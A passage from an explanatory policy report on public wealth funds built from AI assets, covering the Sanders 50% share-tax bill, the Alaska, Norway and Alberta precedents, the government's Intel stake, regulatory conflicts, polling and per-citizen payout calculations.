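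Energy companies make up only 2.9% of the stock holdings in Norway's fund, or about 2% of the whole fund. Technology companies make up 32.2% of the stock holdings, or about 23% of the fund. An AI fund that sold its original assets and bought stocks across the world would still have a large stake in technology, though a much smaller one than a fund that held only AI companies.

A fund that owns AI chips could follow the same approach. Suppose the fund in the earlier machine example puts each year's 35 into a broad portfolio that earns 4% after inflation. After four years it has about 149, and a 3% payout gives citizens about 4.5 a year without buying another machine. A fund that kept replacing its machine could pay 10 a year, but only while each new machine cost the same and earned as much as the last. Diversifying would end that dependence, but it would cut the payout by more than half and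 make citizens wait four years for their first payment.

The Sanders bill would keep the public's wealth in the original asset, because it bars payouts that require selling shares. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that such a fund can use its votes to control AI companies or sell its shares to pay citizens, but can't keep doing both, because technology companies pay very small dividends.

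Norway's figures support the point about cash. In 2025, the companies in its fund paid dividends worth about 1.8% of the value of its shares, so dividends alone wouldn't cover a 3% payout even from a broad portfolio. Norway can sell investments when it needs to, though for now its petroleum income means it doesn't have to. Cameron's choice is less stark than it sounds, because if an AI fund sold 3% of its shares each year, a 50% stake would still be about 37% after ten years, enough for a lot of influence.

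### Where compute differs from oil

Alaska owns the land that it leases to oil companies, and Norway owns the oil under its seabed. Both were charging for public property when they set up their funds. Private companies own most AI chips and data centres, so a government that wants a share has to buy it, collect it as a tax or offer something in return.

Oil is also naturally scarce. When war pushed up its price in 2026, nobody could create a new oil field in response, and existing owners kept the gain. But a rise in chip rents encourages companies to build more data centres. Shortages of electricity or memory can delay the new capacity for years, but they don't permanently limit the world's supply of compute.

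Production costs are another big difference. Norwegian estimates for 2025 show that the state received 695 billion kroner from petroleum and spent only 31 billion on its own petroleum activities. Oil companies keep investing in Norway despite a tax of up to 78% because good fields produce oil for far less than its selling price. AI sales in early 2026 exceeded depreciation by only $4 billion a quarter, before paying for electricity and staff. A 78% profit tax on CoreWeave, which made a loss, would raise nothing. Nvidia's profit looks more like oil income, but it lasts only while rivals can't match its chips.

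A government can issue fewer oil licences this year and have more oil to sell later, though the price may have fallen by then. A chip loses value whether or not anybody uses it, and in the earlier example more than 80% of its four-year surplus arrived in the first two years. Alaska and Norway have had decades to save, and Alaska built a large fund by saving a fairly small part of its oil income. A chip owner that spends the first two years' surplus has little left to save from that generation of chips.

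Finally, an oil company has to go where the oil is, but a company planning a data centre can choose another state or country, and many of its customers won't notice where the model runs. Once the company has built the site and connected it to the grid, the government can charge it much more easily. But if investors expect the government to raise its charges after they build, they may build elsewhere. A tax paid in shares would avoid part of this problem, because it would apply to the company wherever it put its machines.

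### Is there a public resource behind AI?

Leahey answers the ownership problem by arguing that AI does depend on a public resource, human knowledge. He compares training models on articles, books, art and code to drilling for oil. Sanders makes a similar argument about the collective work of the world's creators. The argument has some force, since models would be useless without training data and most of the people whose work developers used received no payment.

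Leahey describes the knowledge used to train AI models as "for lack of a better term, consumed", but the term doesn't really fit, because a book, unlike a barrel of oil, is still there after someone uses it. Resource funds compensate future citizens for oil they will never be able to sell, but future citizens will still have the books. The knowledge also comes from all over the world, and particular people own the copyright to some of it. This makes a better case for paying authors, or for sharing AI's gains internationally, than for a dividend limited to one country's citizens. The argument also applies more naturally to model developers than to chip owners.

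Leahey suggests charging for this knowledge by taxing each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. At his rate of a millionth of a penny per parameter, the tax on a trillion-parameter model would be only $10,000.

Land and grid connections are a closer match for oil. They are limited and impossible to move, and a government often decides who may use them. Byrne's plan for Britain relies on these features. But the public can charge a high price for grid connections only while they are scarce, and expanding the grid makes them less so. The government also has a weaker claim to the proceeds where private companies own the land or the grid. These charges could still provide a fund's first deposits, especially if the fund invested them in something other than data centres.

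### How Alberta's fund stagnated

Alberta, Canada's main oil province, created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska's vote. The province at first saved 30% of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. Then its budget came under pressure. In 1982 the government began spending the fund's investment income, in 1983 it halved the share of resource revenue it saved, and in 1987 it stopped these deposits.

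A fund that spends all its investment income loses purchasing power when prices rise, even if it never touches the original money. Suppose a fund of 100 earns 8% while prices rise by 4%. If it pays out the full 8, it ends the year with 100 but needs 104 to buy what it could before. To keep its purchasing power and sustain the dividend, it could pay out only about 4.

Alberta's fund held about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and about C$18 billion in 2015, while Canadian prices rose by more than 80%. It therefore lost more than a fifth of its purchasing power, despite some new deposits in the 2000s. Alberta's government could respond to an ordinary budget problem by changing a law to stop the deposits, whereas Alaska's legislature can't reduce the 25% minimum without voters' approval.

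A fund can keep growing without constitutional protection. Norway's spending guideline is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, but successive governments have largely kept to it. Norway's large budget surpluses have helped, because the country has rarely had to choose between saving and paying its bills.

### Rules an AI fund could copy

The easiest rule to copy is one that states clearly where the income goes. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, reports that the Trump administration had made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, and that income from the government's shares returns to it with no use specified in advance. A law could instead send all such income to a fund and specify how much the government may spend. If citizens are to have a right to a dividend, the law has to protect the dividend as well as the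 fund, whereas Alaska's constitution protects only the fund.

An AI fund could also copy Norway's payout rule, including spending a little less than the expected return in normal years. A fund that earned Norway's 4.5% after inflation and paid out 5% would lose about half a percent of its purchasing power each year without new deposits, or about 22% over fifty years. If it paid out 3%, its purchasing power would grow by about 1.5% a year. The Sanders bill allows up to 5%, and paying the full 5% would be safe only if AI companies did better over the long run than Norway's worldwide portfolio has.

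A fund that received a large block of AI shares could also diversify, if the law allowed it to sell them. It could sell a fixed fraction each year and invest the proceeds in other industries and countries. Its managers then wouldn't have to guess when AI shares had peaked, though heavy sales could push the price down. Diversifying would protect the fund if AI companies stopped outperforming other companies, but it would give up some gains if they continued to.

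Alaska's permanent lock on its fund's principal would be harder to copy at the federal level. Congress can repeal its own laws, so only a constitutional amendment would protect the money as firmly as Alaska's constitution does, and amendments to the U.S. Constitution are extremely difficult to pass. The federal government also runs a deficit, so if it put cash into a fund, it would in effect be borrowing to invest. Taxpayers would owe interest even in years when the investments lost money. Receiving shares through a tax would avoid the initial borrowing.

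No law can give an AI fund the steady deposits that Alaska and Norway received from oil they already owned. If Norway's fund has a bad year, new oil money can help rebuild it. A fund that started with a single transfer of AI shares would have its full stake from the first day. But if those shares lost half their value before the fund diversified, there might be no second transfer to make up the loss.

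## Choose how the public acquires the stake and who controls it

A government that doesn't already own a resource like oil has five main ways to acquire a stake in AI:

| Route | Who bears the cost | What it offers beyond an ordinary tax | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy assets with borrowed or tax money | Taxpayers | Any return above the cost of the money | No need, since sellers get the full price |
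| Accept gifts of shares | Existing shareholders, and the public if the gift buys favours | A stake without a new tax | Give little, or attach conditions |
| Tax companies in shares | Existing shareholders, including foreign ones | A claim on companies that report no taxable profit, and possibly votes | Stay below the threshold, or move profits or headquarters elsewhere |
| Take shares in return for public support | Taxpayers and existing shareholders | Part of the gain from money the government might have given away | Turn down the support |
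| Charge for data, land or electricity | Site owners, AI companies or their customers | Payment for something the public supplies, without making the government an owner | Use other data, build elsewhere or use less power |

### Paying the market price

Suppose a share in an AI company is likely to earn $8 a year. Investors who want an 8% return because AI companies are risky will pay $100 for it. A government that borrows the $100 at 4% pays $4 a year in interest and expects to keep the other $4 for citizens. That extra $4 is compensation for the risk that the earnings might never arrive, which taxpayers now bear. The public gains only if the share earns more than the cost of the money used to buy it. If the government uses tax money instead of borrowing, that cost is whatever taxpayers would have done with the $100.

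Intel, the American chipmaker, shows how much the timing of a purchase matters. Its shares closed at a record $140.94 on 22 June and at $56.28 on 6 November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*). A fund that borrowed $1 billion to buy at the record would have held about $400 million of shares by November and still owed $1 billion. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the fund would have had no dividends to put towards the interest.

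### The case for a tax paid in shares

The Sanders bill follows a proposal by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Like Sanders, they argue that the public deserves payment for the work and data used to train AI. They say a tax paid in shares would compensate everyone affected at once, while lawsuits would compensate only a few. The tax would also give workers who lose their jobs to AI a claim on AI profits, and give the public a say in how AI companies behave.

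A tax paid in shares could reach companies that a profit tax misses. Technology companies often report losses for years while their share prices rise sharply, and the public would already own part of such a company when it became profitable. Companies also issue shares routinely, so paying the tax would be simple.

Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, recalls economist Dean Baker's similar proposal to replace the 21% corporate income tax with a government stake of the same size. The two can be worth about the same in the long run but produce very different amounts of cash. If a company earns $10 billion and pays out $1 billion in dividends, a 21% tax raises $2.1 billion. A 21% stake brings in $210 million, plus a claim on whatever the company does with the other $9 billion.

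Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this shortage of cash is a serious problem, because a government that kept selling shares to raise money might eventually have no shares left. It could collect new shares every year, but that could leave the private owners with nothing.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz originally suggested that a fund could keep its shares and borrow against them. If Congress spent the full 5% and companies paid dividends of 1%, the Sanders fund would be $280 billion short each year. If it borrowed that amount every year at 5% interest, it would owe about $3.5 trillion after ten years, half of its starting value. In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz say a fund with such a large stake could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence. Selling shares would work better than borrowing, but the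 Sanders bill bars payouts that require it.

### Who pays for a free stake

When a company issues free shares to the public, its factories, software and customers stay the same, so existing shareholders lose whatever the public gains. Those shareholders include billionaires and foreign investors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see this as an advantage, because the United States can't tax the wealth of a Saudi state fund but can dilute its holding in an American company.

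Other shareholders are ordinary savers. New York State's main public pension fund had about 43% of its assets in listed shares in 2023. If a company had to give the public a 50% stake, a pension fund holding $1 billion of its shares would lose $500 million. The fund's pensioners would get part of this back as citizens, but people who own no shares would gain more.

Fear of a second levy could also discourage investment. If investors saw a one-in-five chance of another 50% levy, they would expect to lose 10% of their money, and a project would have to be worth about 11% more to attract them.

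The Sanders bill would also discourage investment more directly, because the fund would receive a free share for every new share the company sold. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million after the first transfer, half of which belongs to the fund. It sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre that will be worth $110 million:

| Value of holdings after the sale | No free shares for the fund | Matching free shares for the fund |
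|---|---|---|
| New investors | $100 million | $100 million |
| Public fund | $505 million | $555 million |
| Original private shareholders | $505 million | $455 million |

The data centre is a good investment, but with the matching rule the original shareholders lose $45 million by approving it. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $200 million, twice what it cost. The company could avoid this loss by borrowing the $100 million, so the rule would encourage AI companies to borrow. Relying on debt can be risky, as CoreWeave's interest bill shows.

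Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect their tax to reduce investment but consider this less serious than the harm AI is already doing. They didn't envisage a controlling public stake in their article, so the bill's 50% stake is a much harsher test of the idea.

Shareholders also bear the cost of a voluntary gift, unless they get favours in return. Owners who give away 5% of a $1 trillion company lose $50 billion, but they recover it if the government bans a competitor or drops a rule and this raises the company's value by about 5.3%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect such deals to be negotiated in private and to give the public non-voting shares or a contractual share of revenue.

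### Would a share tax survive in court?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. If judges treated the Sanders bill as a taking, the government would have to pay the market price for the shares, about $7 trillion, instead of getting them for free.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the biggest legal hurdle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable like dollar bills. Judges are more likely to see a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset as a taking. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds, but no court has settled the question for shares. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November, so they are close to cash. OpenAI is still private, and its shares would be a harder case.

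Judges also look at whether a law affects a broad group of taxpayers and whether the money it raises goes to general purposes. The Sanders bill would apply to one industry and put the proceeds in a special fund, which could count against it. Its supporters can answer that it treats every large AI company alike and that its payments would benefit the whole country.

Opponents could also argue that this is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires the government to divide among the states by population. A state with few AI investors would then owe as much per resident as California, which would make the tax almost unworkable. The bill calls it an excise tax, which is exempt from this requirement, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that people would probably see it as economically equivalent to a property tax.

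### Which companies count as AI companies

A narrow definition of AI leaves out much of the technology, while a broad one can cover almost any software. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the Treasury write the definition and revise it as companies found gaps. Tax officials could also check what a company tells its investors and customers, since a company that promotes its AI to shareholders will have trouble denying to the Treasury that it has any. The Sanders bill would add another check by requiring customers to report AI purchases above $25 million, according to the US Senate summary.

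The bill's $200 million threshold would still create a strong incentive to stay small. A company worth $4 billion would owe nothing with AI receipts of $199 million, but at $201 million it would owe a 50 percent stake, costing its owners $2 billion. A developer might also try to train a good model with slightly less computation than the legal limit, which gets easier as algorithms improve. The Commerce secretary would adjust that limit each year, according to Leddy.

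Separating AI from other businesses could create another way to avoid the tax. Suppose the same investors then own half of an AI company and all of a search company. If the AI company sells its models to the search company too cheaply, each dollar of profit that shifts to the search company is worth 50 cents more to those investors. The fund's directors could object, but they would need to know the fair price.

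The Center Square, a news service, reports warnings that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would tax a company that moved its legal home if it was managed from the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. This would stop the simplest kind of move, but it would not stop a founder from starting the next AI company in another country.

### What the government got from Intel

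The best American precedent for taking shares in return for public support is the Intel deal. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. The government funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in semiconductor grants already awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

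Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The cost to taxpayers depends on whether Intel would have received the grants without the deal. If it would have, the government got the shares for no extra money and Intel's other shareholders bore the cost. If Intel might have failed to qualify for some of the grants, taxpayers paid something for the shares.

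The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51%.

The government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion at the June record and $24 billion on 6 November. Intel's shares reached $63.06 on 3 December, according to *Intel Aktie* (2026), a German market report. International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026) reported that they fell 5.3% during trading the next day. After that fall, the stake was worth roughly $26 billion, almost three times its $8.9 billion purchase price.

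This is an excellent return so far, but Intel pays no dividend, so the government has to sell shares to get cash. A rule that paid out 5% of the stake's value each year would have allowed a payout of about $3 billion in June and $1.2 billion in November. Averaging the value over several years would reduce those swings, but citizens' payouts would still depend heavily on one company.

The government also used its power to get the deal. Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. The board found the proposed terms unattractive but approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing and calls the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A court hearing is due on 10 December.

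Taking shares in return for a subsidy can also defeat the subsidy's purpose. Avi-Yonah cites two former officials who ran the grant programme under President Biden. They warned that turning grants into shares could put Intel at a disadvantage, because its rivals manufacture mainly in cheaper Asian countries and receive direct subsidies. If a company needs $1 billion to cover the extra cost of building in America, and the government takes $1 billion of shares in return, the company's owners have little reason to build there.

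### Charging for what the public supplies

A government could instead charge AI companies for public resources and invest the money. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposed charging big technology companies $0.001 for every word their AI produced. The government would divide the money equally among residents, giving each a couple of hundred dollars a year.

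That fee would add about $750 to the price of a million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words), which was only $2 to $4 on OpenRouter in 2025. Most customers would stop buying, or run open-weight models themselves. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would be easier to sustain, because it would fall along with token prices.

Vincent (2026) proposes presuming that part of a successful AI system's profits came from public data, and taxing that part. If a system earned $10 billion in economic rent and the presumed share was 50%, the tax would apply to $5 billion. If the company could trace half of the useful data to licensed sources, the tax would apply to only $2.5 billion. Developers might try to hide where their data came from by having one model write training text for another, so Vincent would make them trace the first model's data as well. But a company could legitimately reduce its tax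 almost to zero by licensing all its data, which would benefit authors and other data owners but leave less for a citizens' dividend.

Land and electricity are easier to measure, though charging for them would give the public no votes in AI companies. Suppose a grid connection lets a site's owner collect $3 million a year more than the site costs to provide. A government could charge the owner up to that amount each year without making the site unprofitable. The owner would bear most of the charge because customers were already paying as much as they would accept. Where connections are plentiful, the charge would instead raise customers' prices or send the next data centre elsewhere.

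### Can a government profit from AI and regulate it?

If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by 10%, a fund that owned half the company would lose $50 billion. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that such losses would tempt a government to relax rules, limit competition and promote AI even where it was harmful. They prefer taxes on tokens or on data centres' energy use, along with publicly run AI models that compete with private ones.

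Intel's experience gives this argument some support. The Commerce Department's lawyer told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A government that helps one chipmaker find customers is poorly placed to treat that chipmaker's competitors fairly.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning, arguing that the government's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. This example is less convincing because the Norwegian state gets far more money from oil taxes and its own fields than from its wealth fund's few energy shares. If oil income has weakened Norway's climate policy, a tax on AI could create a similar conflict. But governments sometimes adopt policies that threaten their revenue. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's proposed gift, notes that Britain promoted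 electric cars despite its fossil fuel revenue, and that governments tax cigarettes while tightly controlling them.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that voting shares would give the public its own directors, who could see a company's plans early and block harmful ones. But the public could restrain AI companies this way only if the people casting its votes wanted to. Under the Sanders bill, no more than four of the seven commissioners could come from one party, and separate seats would go to people representing labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. These commissioners might well put safety first, but Congress would control the spending and could come under pressure to choose commissioners who would protect the payout.

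Avi-Yonah thinks the government would need more control through a golden share, which can give its holder a veto over major decisions. He also warns that voters might blame the government for harm caused by a company it partly owned. The risk of blame could make politicians more careful about safety, or less willing to buy a stake.

Public directors could also weaken competition. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the fund's directors would sit on the boards of rival companies and pursue the same goals. The bill forbids them to coordinate how the companies compete, but that ban would be hard to enforce. Suppose two developers each earn $5 billion, and would each earn $8 billion if they stopped undercutting each other. A fund that owned half of both companies would gain $3 billion, but their customers would pay at least $6 billion more. Citizens as a whole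 would lose money if most of those customers were domestic.

Two protections could reduce these conflicts. Non-voting shares would stop politicians from using the fund to run companies, but the government would still profit from lenient rules. Independent managers, such as those at Norway's central bank, could make it harder for ministers to favour particular companies, but the politicians who write AI laws would still want money for the dividend.

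Limiting how much of the fund any one company can make up deals with the financial conflict more directly. If a company makes up 30% of a fund and a new rule halves that company's value, the fund loses 15%, compared with 1% under a 2% limit. The fund would also need to own plenty of businesses outside AI, because a rule for the whole industry could otherwise hurt most of its holdings at once.

All three protections make sense for a fund whose main purpose is to pay a dividend. They would leave the public without votes, but regulators can require safety tests without owning shares. If the main purpose is to control AI companies, the fund needs voting shares and managers who are willing to accept a smaller dividend.

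### Would later governments keep paying?

A voluntary deal is the easiest to undo. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or a later one could cancel a contractual stake without consulting the public. A law would be harder to undo, but under the Sanders bill Congress could keep the fund and still stop the payments.

Citizens would have a stronger claim if each owned shares or fund units outright. The rule against taking property without compensation, which threatens the share tax, would then protect them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider giving shares directly to the public but note that most small shareholders are passive, so the public would lose much of its influence over the companies. People who need money might also sell their stakes.

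Public support could make a dividend harder to cancel, and early polling was favourable. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about a proposal that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half of the respondents read that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that "a Senator" had:

| Response | Unnamed senator | Sanders named |
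|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The claim that about seven in ten Americans back the idea comes from the 69% support in the first column. Support was 64% with Sanders named, but each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference could be chance. Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favour, according to Verasight.

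Much of this support may be weak. Most supporters chose only "somewhat". The question didn't offer "not sure", which 35% chose when the same survey asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety. It also didn't mention losses for pension funds, the risk of less investment or who would control the shares. "Owned by the American public" probably sounds better to many people than "owned by the government". Sanders published the bill on 18 June and the survey ran that day and the next, so few respondents could have heard much debate about it.

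Support was higher for direct regulation, which doesn't require public ownership. In the same survey, 81% said the federal government should have the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results.

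## Calculate the payment per person

Each example below starts with $1,000 per person in a country of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, for a total of $340 billion. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, taxpayers would owe $40 a year in interest for each citizen.

These are the assumptions, all in today's dollars and before tax:

| What the fund buys | Assumed income | Assumed payout |
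|---|---|---|
| Chips, bought once | $350 in the first year after running costs, falling 33% a year (the earlier estimate of how fast better chips push down rents); no income or resale value after five years | All the income |
| Chips, replaced every six years | $350 a year for six years, then nothing; new chips cost and earn the same | Whatever is left after putting $167 a year into a replacement reserve, which earns no interest |
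| A broad fund of shares and bonds | 4% a year after inflation and costs | 4% of the fund's value |
| Shares in one model developer | No dividends, and a share price that stays level | $40 a year from selling shares |

Each citizen would then receive:

| Year | Chips, bought once | Chips, replaced | Broad fund | Developer's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $350 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $235 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
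| 3 | $158 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| 4 | $106 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| 5 | $71 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| 6 | $0 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| 7 | $0 | $183 | $40 | $40 |
| Total, before rounding | $919 | $1,283 | $280 | $280 |
| Assets left | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $720 |

The fund that makes a single chip purchase pays the most in the first two years, but citizens get back $81 less than the fund spent. The fund could still truthfully advertise a 35% payout in the first year.

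### Is a 35% yield realistic?

The 35% depends on the rental price, the number of hours customers rent the chip and the full cost of the system. The chip in the earlier examples cost $30,000, rented for $2 an hour and cost 50 cents an hour to run. If the building and its power equipment add $7,500, the full cost is $37,500. If customers rent the chip around the clock, it earns $13,140 a year after running costs, or 35% of the full cost. If they rent it only 80% of the time and the running costs stay the same, it earns 26%.

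Contract prices imply a similar yield. The recent three-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors collected pay a little over $20 million a year per megawatt, and IREN's site costs about $44 million per megawatt to build and equip. If running costs take a quarter of the rent, the yield is about 34%. Five-year contracts yield only 17% to 32% on the same basis. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different sites and chips. Still, 35% looks reasonable for a fund that finds good tenants quickly, but too high for one that wants a guaranteed income for five years.

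### What chips could pay every year

The fund that buys chips once could stop its payments from shrinking by buying some new chips each year. After one year, its original chips earn only as much as $671 of new ones would. It therefore has to spend $329 of its $350 on new chips to earn $350 again the following year, which leaves $21 for the citizen. As a formula:

**lasting payment = amount invested × (yield − yearly fall in rent)**

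The payment is the small difference between two large percentages, so modest errors in either can wipe it out. The columns below use the range that Epoch AI's estimate of chip improvement implies for the yearly fall in rent:

| First-year yield | Rent falls 26% a year | Rent falls 33% a year | Rent falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$15 | −$79 | −$148 |
| 35% | $85 | $21 | −$48 |
| 45% | $185 | $121 | $52 |

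A negative figure is the amount citizens would have to add each year to keep the fund's income steady. With the central figures, chips pay about half as much as the broad fund, and less than the $40 interest on the borrowed $1,000.

The calculation leaves out buildings. If a fifth of the money went on a building that kept its value, the fund would have to set aside only $263 a year for chips, and the payment would rise to $87 before repairs. The calculation also assumes that running costs fall as fast as rents. If they stayed at 50 cents an hour while the $2 rent fell by 33% a year, a fund that bought chips only once would pay $350, $197, $94 and $24 in its first four years, then nothing. Its citizens would get back about $665 of their $1,000.

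The fund that replaces its chips every six years does much better only because its rents never fall. An investment of $1,000 that returns $2,100 over six years would attract many competitors. Investors who want 8% a year would accept about $216 a year, so roughly $134 of the $350 is economic rent. If competition removed that rent, the payment would drop from $183 to about $50.

The chips may also stop earning before six years. If they stopped after four, the reserve would contain only $667, enough to replace two-thirds of them. The payment would fall to about $67, even if the manager planned for the shorter life from then on.

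### The broad fund and the developer's shares

The broad fund's $40 is the easiest number in the table to defend, because Norway's fund has earned slightly more than 4% a year after inflation and costs. If the broad fund earned 3% instead and kept paying out 4% of its value each year, the payment would fall to about $30 after thirty years.

The developer's shares also pay $40 at first, but the money comes from selling part of the stake each year. If the share price never rose, the last shares would be sold in year 25. For the payment to last, the price has to rise by 4% a year after inflation, and even then citizens would own a smaller part of the company each year.

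Anthropic's shares show how uncertain the proceeds would be. A citizen's $1,000 would have bought about 12 shares at the offering price of $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day close of just over $97. The shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The citizen's stake would have been worth $890 at the low and $1,283 at the 30 November close. Raising $40 would have required selling 4.5% of the original shares at the low, but only 3.1% at that close days later.

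At today's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a dividend from Anthropic wouldn't add much. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If Anthropic paid out cash at that rate and kept nothing for its compute commitments, a $1,000 stake would receive about $5 a year, so a buyer at this price is paying almost entirely for future growth.

### The promise of $1,000 a year

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the bill could provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. The Center Square gets $1,045 by using a slightly smaller population. A family of four would receive over $4,000 a year. But paying everyone $1,000 a month, the amount in Altman's trial, would require a fund of about $82 trillion at the same payout rate.

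The fund can't sell its shares, so it would need another source of cash for the payments. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call, though he accepted that many AI companies weren't profitable. If dividends were 1% of market value, each person would receive $206, before the cost of running the fund.

To pay the full $1,029 from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because half would go to the private investors who would own the other half of the shares. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate. Many of the other companies want to spend more than they earn on data centres.

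In *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, Munis (2026) recounts that a reporter asked Sanders what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, and he replied, "We will see what happens." Sanders added that Americans couldn't lose money because they would receive the shares without buying them. But people who had budgeted for $1,029 a year would be $823 short if they received only $206.

Congress could change the bill to allow sales, but sales on this scale could sustain the payment only if share prices kept rising faster than inflation. If the fund holds $1,000 of shares that pay a 1% dividend, a 5% payout is $50. Dividends provide $10, so the fund has to sell $40 of shares. If share prices rise by 4% a year after inflation, the remaining shares are worth about $1,000 again at the end of the year, and the fund can repeat this indefinitely. If prices only keep up with inflation, the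 fund shrinks by 4% a year in real terms. After twenty years, it is worth $442 in today's money and pays $22 a year.

A fall in prices makes this worse if the fund has promised a fixed amount. A fund that holds $1,000 of shares with no dividend and has promised $50 a year sells 5% of its original shares each year, so it lasts twenty years at a level price. If the price drops by a quarter before the first sale and stays there, the fund has to sell 6.7% a year and lasts fifteen years. A fund that pays a fixed percentage of its value never runs out in this way, but its payments to citizens fall as soon as the price does.

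### What small stakes would pay

The Algorithm, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review, valued the 5% stake that OpenAI might give the government at $42.6 billion, or about $320 for each of 133 million American households if the government handed out the shares directly. At a 4% annual payout, this one-time grant of equity would provide each household with about $13 a year.

OpenAI's valuation has since risen by nearly half, to $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $470 per household. Each household would receive about $19 a year, $6 more than at the earlier valuation.

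The table shows the published stakes per person instead of per household so they can be compared. Payments from the smaller stakes are based on an assumed 4% payout, which would probably require selling shares.

| Stake | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the AI companies, under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion in June | $20,588 | $1,029 at 5%, or $206 from 1% dividends |
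| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion at the March valuation | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion in November | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion at its listing | $221 | $9 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company, the example used for Trump's plan | $60 billion | $176 | $7 |

Anthropic hasn't promised to divide its stake among all Americans. Doing so would pay each person $9 a year, which would be a poor use of $75 billion. The same 4% payout, $3 billion a year, would give 300,000 displaced workers $10,000 each.

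The valuations are uncertain. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). Investors then paid $11 billion for less than 1% of the company, and that sale set the value of the whole company at $1.25 trillion. Under the US Senate bill, the Treasury could use the latest transaction to value shares that don't trade publicly. Half of OpenAI would then be valued at $625 billion instead of $700 billion, which would lower the most Congress could spend by $11 per American.

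Expectations for Anthropic varied even more. Anthropic announced in May that investors had valued it at $965 billion. Deutscher reports that one shareholder suggested aiming for closer to $1 trillion at the November listing, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) mentions an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. The final value was about $1.5 trillion. A 5% stake would have been worth $147 per American at a valuation of $1 trillion and $294 at $2 trillion.

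### What the 2026 fall in chip shares would do to payments

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell by 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, calculates a combined loss of 25.3% and notes that the index hadn't fallen by more than 10% two months in a row since 2008. The index needs to rise by about 34% to recover.

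Whether this was a disaster for a fund depends on when it bought. The table follows $1,000 invested in the index at the end of 2025, ignoring dividends:

| Date in 2026 | Value of the investment | 5% payout at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June (record close) | $2,066 | $103 |
| 30 September | $1,783 | $89 |
| 30 November | $1,333 | $67 |
| 4 December | $1,322 | $66 |

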